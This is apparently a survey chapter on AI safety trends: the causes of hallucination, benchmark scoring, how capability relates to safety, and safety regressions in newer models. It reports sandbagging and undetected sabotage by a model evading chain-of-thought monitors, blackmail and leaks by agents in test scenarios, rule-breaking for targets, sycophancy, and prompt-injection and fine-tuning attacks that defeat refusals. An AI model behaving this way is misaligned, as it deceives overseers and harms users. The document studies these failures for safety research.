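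The change from autocomplete to chat probably also reduced toxic output in everyday use. In Google's tests of GLaM, the toxicity of a continuation closely followed the toxicity of its prompt. A model that continues text from the web will often receive hostile prompts, whereas someone who asks an assistant for a recipe gives it little hostile text to imitate. The effect of product filters is the hardest to estimate, because a company can block an abusive reply before the user sees it. An outside tester who sees no abuse then cannot tell whether the model or the filter is responsible. Nobody appears to have published a measurement that separates the two.

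### Why predicting text produces falsehoods

Hallucination begins in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate the patterns in its training text. Spelling mistakes disappear as models improve because spelling follows regular patterns. If a model has never seen a particular person's birthday, it can't work it out, because birthdays follow no pattern. But it has seen many sentences that state a birthday, so it can write another one just as fluently.

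Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show mathematically why this leads to errors even if the training text contains none. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting, because one can count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If half the statements to be sorted are valid and half are random errors, then:

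share of errors in the model's own text ≥ 2 × share of statements it sorts wrongly − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. The term before it is small for questions with many possible wrong answers. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is about 0.005. If a model wrongly sorts 10% of birthday statements and δ is zero, at least 19% of the birthday statements it writes will be false.

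For facts that follow no pattern, a simpler estimate comes from a statistical method that Alan Turing devised. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This also explains why models are seldom wrong about Einstein's birthday, which appears in many documents, but are often wrong about one that appears only in an obituary.

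Other hallucinations occur because the model is badly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and counted correctly. A new kind of system therefore removed one cause of hallucination, but reasoning cannot recover a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

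Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues argue that it is inevitable only for models that closely match their training text. For example, a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki accepts that hallucination is inevitable but denies that this explains the problems people have in practice. Both positions allow for much lower rates than today's.

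### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train models to be more accurate and more honest about what they do not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after this stage partly because most tests reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Any guess that might be right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know", even a guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right only once in 365 times.

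A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. The expected score from answering is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table gives the expected score from answering at three levels of confidence. "I don't know" always earns 0.

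| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty of 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty, the model should answer in all three cases. With a penalty of 9, it should answer only when it is 95% sure.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how this can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. If each wrong answer loses a point, however, o4-mini scores −51 out of 100 and gpt-5-thinking-mini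 scores −4.

This explains why a developer competing for a high ranking might tolerate guessing, but OpenAI acknowledges that tests do not themselves cause hallucinations. It is unclear how much hallucination rates would fall if every major benchmark penalised errors. A penalty also helps only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. GPT-4's stated probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

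### Hallucination rates in 2026

One benchmark already penalises errors. *AA-Omniscience*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, asks 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer and gets nothing if it declines, and the total is scaled to between −100 and 100. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8 and only three scored above zero. Artificial Analysis reported a best score of 33 in spring 2026, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads its newest results with 54. No model in those results answered more than 68% of the questions correctly, so Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on at most 14%.

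Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which readers can easily misunderstand. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

Since the overall score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
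|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | about 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, newest results | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1's rate of 69% means that when the model lacks the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. It does not mean that 69% of the model's answers are false. DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports a similar pattern in GPT-5.5, which gave more correct answers than its rivals but also more wrong ones.

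How often a model declines to answer can greatly change its hallucination rate. In an earlier 2026 edition of the benchmark, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, because it almost always declined when it could not answer correctly. That does not make it a good source of information, since a low rate is valuable only if the model also answers many questions correctly.

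Measured hallucination rates also depend on how hard the test is. Vectara, a company that measures how faithfully models summarise documents, replaced its test with a larger and harder one meant to challenge newer models. A model's hallucination rate can be higher on the new test even if the model has not become worse, so comparing rates across the two versions is misleading.

Web search lets a model look up a fact instead of recalling it. OpenAI notes that some models get nearly every SimpleQA question right, probably because they can search, whereas o4-mini got 24% right. A model that can search may still give false answers, because a page may be wrong, the model may misreport it, and some questions have no available answer. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the type of question, the tools the model could use, and how often it declined to answer.

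### Predictions that hallucination would soon end

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025", according to Nieman Lab. Less than a year later, Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024) reported a similar forecast from a former Google researcher.

Suleyman's prediction was wrong. In September 2025 OpenAI still described hallucination as a fundamental challenge for all large language models, and some reasoning models released that year hallucinated more than their predecessors. The forecast in Fortune is harder to judge, because a problem can be solvable before anyone has solved it. But o4-mini, released in April 2025, a year after the forecast, answered three-quarters of the SimpleQA questions incorrectly.

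Some pessimistic forecasts also look too strong. The linguist Emily Bender said in 2023 that hallucination "isn't fixable", because it comes from a mismatch between the technology and its proposed uses. The large gains on AA-Omniscience since November 2025 show that developers can at least greatly reduce it. Nielsen (2025), in *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, predicted more modestly that hallucinations would become rarer as models grew. The trend since then mostly supports this prediction, although GPT-5.5 shows that a model can know more and still guess too often.

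Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were more cautious than Suleyman. *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* stood at 8% before it closed, and *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?* later stood at 45%. Neither question sets a numerical threshold, so some traders may be betting on whether people will call the problem fixed.

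### Why unprompted abuse fell further

The gap between the two problems is smaller than it looks from the headline figures, because OpenAI's harassment rate comes from everyday conversations, while AA-Omniscience consists of questions chosen to be hard. It would be fairer to compare hallucination on hard questions with abuse under deliberate provocation, and both are still common. Both problems also remain open, since developers have mitigated them without solving either. Still, no leading chatbot insults ordinary users nearly as often as it misinforms them, and there are three likely reasons.

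Toxic output is easier to detect than hallucination because a classifier can usually recognise abuse from the text alone. Gehman and colleagues agreed with Perspective API on 88% of a sample of human-written documents and 80% of a sample of machine-written ones. The tool had serious flaws, such as overestimating toxicity in harmless sentences like "I'm a gay man", but it was accurate enough to help developers filter training data and score thousands of outputs automatically. A false date, by contrast, looks exactly like a true one. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) avoided this problem by asking 29 models about his own life, where he knew the right answers. Language models acting as judges then detected the known errors well, scoring 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, but few subjects have an expert available to check every answer.

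Refusal also works better against toxic output than against hallucination. A user who wants help with a letter loses nothing if the model never insults anyone, but a user who asks a factual question goes without an answer when the model declines. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined more than half the questions. Developers therefore have to weigh fewer errors against fewer answers, and customers may not always prefer the more cautious model.

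The third reason is that truth depends on the world outside the model. *Innovation* (2026) observes that an earlier version of Kalai's theory has no notion of truth beyond the training documents. Under that version, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it makes a statement that Wikipedia does not contain, even if the statement is correct. A model could pass that test and still repeat Wikipedia's mistakes or give outdated answers. Checking a claim properly means consulting a reliable source, and sometimes none exists.

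In some settings, the two problems become more alike. When a model summarises a document, the document provides the facts, so a checker can compare the summary with it. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how Vectara improved such checks by giving a judging model human-labelled examples of hallucinations. Conversely, a polite sentence that repeats a false stereotype may contain no offensive words, and a classifier may need information about the group to recognise the harm. Progress is therefore likely to be faster on hallucination where the model works from a given text, and slower on toxicity where the abuse is subtle.

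## Whether more capable models are safer without extra safety work

Some safety problems shrink as models become more capable. For example, a model that knows more makes fewer factual mistakes, even if its developer does nothing about hallucination. Other problems show no consistent link with capability, and a few get worse, so developers can't solve every safety problem just by building better models.

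### How to compare safety with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely scores on popular safety benchmarks follow general capability. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
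2. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the model's capability score, and it captured about 71% of the variation in the results. A small Qwen model scored −7.56, for example, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

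For *n* models with no ties, the Spearman correlation is:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The Spearman correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was about 0.68.

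### Results by type of safety benchmark

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on scalable oversight (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Judging everyday moral questions (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Text chosen to fool older models (ANLI) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
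| Avoiding discrimination in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Stating accurate levels of confidence (RMS calibration error) | 0.20 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous (BBQ) | −0.37 |
| Resisting three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

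The benchmarks with high correlations mostly test what a model knows or understands. ETHICS, for instance, tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves in games when wrongdoing would help it win. The difference resembles that between understanding values and caring about them. More capable models did better on ETHICS but did not behave better in MACHIAVELLI's games.

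The adverse results also need careful interpretation. A Spearman correlation uses only the order of the models, so it can be large even when their scores are close together. MACHIAVELLI scores differed little between models. The weapons benchmark gives an adverse result almost by definition, because it counts correct answers on dangerous subjects against the model. A model that knows more biology will usually score worse on it, whether or not it would share that knowledge with a user.

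The choice of metric can also determine whether capability appears to help. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual outcomes. Suppose one model says it is 60% sure of every answer and is right 60% of the time, while another says it is 95% sure and is right 85% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident, but the second has the better Brier score (about 0.14 compared with 0.24, where lower is better) because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for calibration measured by the Brier score and 0.20 for a metric that isolates calibration.

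### Newer tests of the link

The 2024 results come from models that predate reasoning models and most agents. More recent studies support the warning that a safety score may really measure capability, but they make it harder to sort safety problems by how they correlate with capability.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that claim to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. The accuracy version of BBQ, a popular bias test, produced a ranking closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model, so an apparent fall in bias may be a gain in reasoning.

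Agent benchmarks have similar problems. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues studied R-Judge, in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. The correlation between accuracy on R-Judge and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.71 when they averaged accuracy on the safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they counted just the safe records. By the benchmark's usual metric, a program that labelled every record unsafe would have outscored five of the 21 models.

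Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can mislead. The correlation was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, and fell to 0.16 after they tested more. They recommend reporting which models were tested along with any safety score.

Two studies of harmful behaviour by agents do not support the idea that capability alone makes agents behave well. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of model quality. Wang and colleagues tested 21 models in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, and found that models with higher scores on knowledge tests were more likely to do so (the correlation between test scores and avoiding these actions was −0.44).

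### Prompt injection and the 0.64 correlation

Prompt injection is often cited as a problem that grows with capability. In their May 2026 review, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.64 between a model's capability and its vulnerability to hidden instructions. They add that the pattern depends on context and does not extend to standard safety benchmarks.

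The figure comes from *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, first published in December 2023). The researchers hid instructions in emails, web pages, tables, news articles and code, and counted how often each of 25 models followed them. They measured capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. GPT-4, the highest-rated model, followed the hidden instructions 31% of the time, while Dolly, the lowest-rated, followed them 9% of the time. Yi and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at following instructions in general, including malicious ones.

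This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It was 0.66 for the text tasks but about zero for the code task. It also depends heavily on two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo. Across the other 23 models in the published table, the correlation falls to about 0.40. The models were also about three years old when the 2026 review cited the figure.

Newer models do not show the same pattern. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to hijack (the correlation between capability and successful attacks was −0.31), but with only 13 models, a correlation that weak could easily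 be due to chance.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar correlation of −0.28 for agents that work through a computer's command line. However, its plot of this relationship omits GPT-5, which was highly capable and fairly vulnerable. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, compared with 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated a hidden instruction as a necessary part of the job and carried it out alongside the user's request.

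Skill at following instructions can also help defenders. *Raccoon* (2024) found that more capable models were again easier to trick, this time into revealing an application's private instructions. But when the developer's instructions included a defence, the worst-case success rate of simple attacks fell from about 99% to 3% for GPT-4, and from about 84% to 26% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 therefore resisted these attacks better than GPT-3.5 only when the developer had written a defence.

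### Capability and safety spending rise together

None of these correlations can show what capability does by itself. The developers with the most money usually build the most capable models, and they can also afford more safety training, testing and filtering. If their models are safer, the reason could be capability, safety work or both.

Suppose that safety depends only on capability and safety spending, and that each has a constant effect. When researchers compare models by capability alone, they will observe:

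apparent effect of capability = true effect of capability + (effect of each unit of safety spending × extra spending that accompanies each unit of capability)

For example, if one more unit of capability lowers a safety score by 2 points, one more unit of safety spending raises it by 3, and developers add one unit of spending for each unit of capability, the apparent effect of each unit of capability is −2 + 3 = +1. More capable models would look safer even though capability had made them less safe. If developers then cut safety spending, the score would fall.

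Something like this may have happened with prompt injection. Developers had few effective defences in 2023, so the correlation from that year may be closer to the effect of capability alone. By 2026 some of the richest developers were training their models to resist such attacks. This would explain why the correlation changed sign, but it is a guess, because the studies also used different attacks and measures of capability.

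Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences in spending. In the contest, Claude Opus 4.5 was more robust than the smaller Sonnet 4.5, which was more robust than Haiku 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a model's family and training method mattered more than its raw capability. The results from Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that size has no consistent effect. Attacks succeeded less often on the larger of two Gemma 3 models (13.8% versus 18.7%), but more often on the larger of two Qwen2.5 models (25.7% versus 20.9%). These comparisons are still imperfect, because a developer may give its flagship model more safety training than its cheaper ones.

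Base models, which have had only pretraining, are better evidence because most safety training comes later. Ren and colleagues tested 27 of them and found almost the same correlation for sycophancy as in chat models (−0.66 and −0.67). The correlation for avoiding misconceptions was also high, at 0.70. Safety spending is therefore unlikely to explain most of either trend. A cleaner experiment would train models of several sizes with the same data and the same safety work, but this would be expensive at the scale of current products.

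### Problems that shrink, stay or grow

The table sorts the main problems by what seems to happen to them as models become more capable. The placements are judgements, and they cover only models that existed when the studies were done.

| Trend | Problems | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink | Repeating common misconceptions, misjudging everyday moral questions, misreading unusual text | Fairly strong, but the tests mostly measure knowledge and understanding |
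| No consistent trend | Social bias, poor calibration, prompt injection, jailbreaks | Moderate, because results vary with the test and the developer |
| Grow | Knowledge useful for weapons, sycophancy, blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | Strong for knowledge, moderate for sycophancy, weak for blackmail and leaks |

Greater capability can reduce a problem without solving it. For example, models still hallucinate on hard questions. Problems that grow by default can be curbed, and Anthropic reports having almost eliminated blackmail in its tests of Claude. Dangerous knowledge is harder to deal with because much of it overlaps with what a good biologist or programmer needs.

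Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers leave the shrinking problems to general progress and concentrate on those that will persist or get worse. This is sensible when the benchmark accurately measures the problem. But a researcher who saw the scores on ETHICS and stopped working on machine ethics would miss the poor behaviour in MACHIAVELLI.

### Whether safety research needs the most capable models

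More capable models could also help indirectly, by making safety research possible. Leaders of AI companies have argued that researchers need the most advanced models to study some dangers and develop some safeguards. If so, progress on safety might require more capable models, even where greater capability does not make models safer by itself.

An online analysis from September 2026 tested this claim on 521 safety papers and blog posts published between 2019 and 2025. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how much the central result of each depended on advanced AI. It could not score 44 of them for lack of evidence, and the other 477 divided as follows:

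| Score | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result did not depend on experiments with AI models | 12.4% |
| 2 | Models behind the frontier were enough | 52.0% |
| 3 | More capable models strengthened the work, but weaker ones could also establish the main result | 32.9% |
| 4 | The result required a frontier model | 2.7% |

Formal definitions of reward hacking, for example, scored 1, while OpenAI's work on training o1 to think through written safety rules scored 4. The share scoring 4 was higher, at 7.3%, among the most cited work, which suggests influential research depends on frontier models somewhat more often.

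The scores have had little validation. The analyst labelled only ten papers by hand, and the language model matched five of those labels exactly and differed by one level on the other five. None of the ten involved a score of 4, so the accuracy of the 2.7% figure is unknown. The figure seemed fairly stable, though. When the analyst reworded the instructions to favour one side or the other, the share scoring 4 stayed between 0% and 5% in a sample of 100 papers. The collection also leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, where dependence on frontier models is probably highest.

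The analysis covers what the research needed, not whether it solved any problems. A paper could score 2 for a defence tested on a small model, even if that defence later failed on a larger one. The low share of work that needed frontier models suggests that researchers can start on most safety problems without waiting for better models, but they may still need those models to find out whether their solutions work.

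## Mitigated failures that return in newer models

A safeguard that works on one model may work less well on the next, because new training can undo behaviour that earlier training put in place, even if nobody meant to change it. If this happens often, an old model's good safety record is weak evidence of its successor's safety, and developers, who release new models every few months, have to repeat some of their safety work each time.

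### What counts as a reopening

To show that a mitigated problem has returned, testers need a worse score from a later model on the same test under the same conditions. These conditions include the number of attempts, the tools the model can use, any filters around it and how testers judge its answers. If any of these changed, the worse score may be due to that change and not to the model.

A failure may seem to return because the test has become harder. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) rewrites the prompts of a 2024 safety benchmark because the old ones had become ineffective. Across 14 recent models, the new prompts were on average 0.06 points harder than the 2024 set. Anyone who compared an old model's score on the 2024 prompts with a new model's score on the rewritten ones could mistake that difference for a decline in safety.

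A failure that seems new may also have gone unnoticed in earlier models. If testers discover that a model leaks passwords, they have to test its predecessor before they can say that the newer model is worse. Small differences between models may be due to chance. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.93 on refusing to write extremist propaganda, where the older o1 scored a perfect 1, but the category had only 30 prompts and o4-mini failed two.

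The cases below are evidence about how long mitigations last. They don't add to the number of open problems, because none of these problems had been retired.

### New training and the o3 regression

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports the clearest case. OpenAI tested o3, o4-mini and the earlier o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that draws on publicly available facts, and o3 gave wrong answers about twice as often as o1.

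| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The last column gives the share of questions left unanswered if both published figures are shares of all the questions. On that reading, o3 attempted far more questions than o1. Its share of right answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o1 would score 31 per 100 questions and o3 would score 26, even though o3 answered more questions correctly.

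OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less. It attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, but did not know why and called for more research. New training is the likely cause, though the system card does not identify which part.

The same release improved on other tests. When people tried to trick the models into identifying someone from a photograph, o3 scored 0.95, compared with 0.77 for o1. Whether o3 was safer than o1 therefore depends on which failure matters to the user.

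A milder version of the same regression appeared at another company 15 months later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model hallucinated slightly more than Opus 4.8 despite being more accurate overall.

### Later fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on their own examples. This can weaken refusals that the developer trained into it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and it then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data with no harmful content also weakened its refusals, though less.

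This counts as a returned failure because the researchers put the same harmful requests to the model before and after. It also means that a developer's own tests cannot show that every product built on its model is safe. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of the security of AI-written code, cites evidence that the damage varies across categories of harm, so a customer who checks only one category could miss it. The study also cites a paper in which safety training made models more resistant to jailbreaks but less robust on classification tasks.

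### New languages, images and longer conversations

Safety training covers some kinds of input better than others. Most models in *AIR-BENCH Live* were modestly less safe when prompts were not in English. For a model that has always accepted those languages, this is a gap in the original mitigation rather than a failure that has returned. But if a company adds a language, or lets users send images or speech, its product can become less safe than the previous version even if the model handles English text as safely as before.

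Developers can test for this when they add the new input. OpenAI acknowledges the known risks of image inputs, and it trained o3 and o4-mini to refuse to identify people in photographs or guess their jobs from their appearance.

The effect of conversation length is harder to test, because long conversations usually differ from short ones in many other ways. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes a method in which another language model plays the attacker and keeps the conversation going, while the harmful goal, the roles, the model's settings and the scoring stay the same. Any change in safety as the conversation grows is then more likely to be due to its length.

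### Changed instructions and the Grok episode

A company can also bring back an old failure without retraining the model. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages on X. In its apology, xAI blamed a change to the code that supplied Grok's instructions and said the underlying language model was not at fault. The instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist.

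xAI published no scores from the same test before and after the change, so the episode does not meet the strict standard for a reopening. The evidence is still strong, because the company traced the messages to a specific change and removed it. Testing the language model before its release could not have prevented the episode, since xAI changed the instructions afterwards.

### Harder-to-monitor reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

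Developers use automated monitors to check a reasoning model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra said that Astra is harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack reported that the system card calls this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

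When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being caught, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in innocent-looking text. OpenAI stressed that most of these findings come from tests in which it had told Astra to avoid detection.

This counts as a reopening of the problem of overseeing AI systems, because OpenAI compared both models and found the newer one harder to monitor. It does not mean that Astra misbehaves more. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. What matters for safety is the product of two rates:

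undetected misbehaviour = rate of misbehaviour × share that monitors miss

Suppose an older model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 tasks and monitors miss 10% of those cases, so one goes undetected. If its successor misbehaves half as often but monitors miss 30% of cases, 1.5 go undetected. OpenAI has not published the figures needed for this calculation for Astra. If the flags in its simulation depended partly on reading the chain of thought, some of the fall in flagged misbehaviour could also be due to monitors missing cases.

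### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor planned for release that October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

OpenAI had said GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol on this behaviour, so the failure could have returned in GPT-6.1 Astra and been caught before it reached the public. But OpenAI has not published scores for the two Astra models on the same test. It may instead have written harder tests or raised its standard after the summer's incidents, in which case GPT-6.1 Astra might have been no worse than its predecessor.

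### Anthropic's change of risk rating

In July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by Claude Opus 5 as "very low", although higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. In September, it rated the same risk for Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". Anyone who compared only these two models might conclude that the newer one was less well aligned.

The rating changed between the two releases, however. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the risk as "low rather than very low" and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the rating "remains" low. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit. Anthropic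 changed the rating because it had learned something about its models that made it less sure of its earlier judgement, so the change is not a reopening.

Such ratings are also too coarse to use as test scores. The summary of the Mythos 5 system card originally gave the risk as "low", but Anthropic corrected it in June to match the "very low" in the body. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards at length, complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes", though he tentatively agreed that the risk was still low in November.

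The detailed results for Opus 5.5 are better evidence of regression than the rating. In long conversations, the model did better than Opus 5 on requests about biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, so some of its compliance with malicious requests may be a side effect of reducing needless refusals.

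### How often scores get worse

Individual cases cannot show how common regressions are, because people tend to write about the striking ones. A better method is to run the same test on successive models from many companies.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares how often older and newer models break rules to reach a target when acting as agents. The researchers ran the same 40 scenarios on an older and a newer model from each of nine product families, with the same panel of four judges. The newer model broke the rules more often in four families and less often in five. Most of the changes were small enough to be chance, but the increases of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT were not. No family's rate fell by clearly more than chance, although violations became clearly less severe in three families.

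Safety scores can also get worse and then recover. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to evolve varied attacks against Google's open Gemma models. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. The researchers repeated each search only three times, and the results for Gemma 2 varied a lot, so they treat the direction of the change as suggestive. Misinformation attacks still succeeded 52.8% of the time against Gemma 4.

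*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* found a similar rise and fall in the gap between a model's ability to write code that works and its ability to write code that is also secure. For models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap widened at the middle version and had narrowed by the newest. The widening appeared only when each model had 50 attempts per task, so a study that allowed one attempt would have missed it. A study that compared only the first and last versions would also have missed it.

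Across the industry, newer models seem to be safer on some tests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found that those released later tended to have lower violation rates (a correlation of −0.61). But violation rates can fall overall even if many individual releases are worse than the ones they replace, so a customer who upgrades from one version to the next may not benefit from the trend.

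These studies are too few and too different to give a single rate. In the nine-family study, which comes closest to a direct answer, two in nine upgrades made an agent clearly worse.

### Regression testing

Regression testing comes from software engineering. When programmers fix a bug, they keep the test that exposed it and rerun it on every later version, in case a new change brings the bug back. AI developers can do the same with jailbreaks and other failures. OpenAI, for example, checked that GPT-6 Astra resisted the jailbreaks that testers had found earlier.

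This method works well when exactly the same failure returns, but attackers rarely need to reuse an attack. In the Gemma study, 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that produced harmful content from one generation also worked on another. A developer that tested Gemma 3 only with attacks that had worked on Gemma 2 would have seen very few succeed, even though a new search for attacks showed that Gemma 3 was more vulnerable. A good programme therefore combines old attacks with new ones, as OpenAI did when it ran new automated attacks on Astra.

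Old tests can also lose their value if models learn them. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that when every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). A regression test should therefore include questions that the developer has kept out of the training data.

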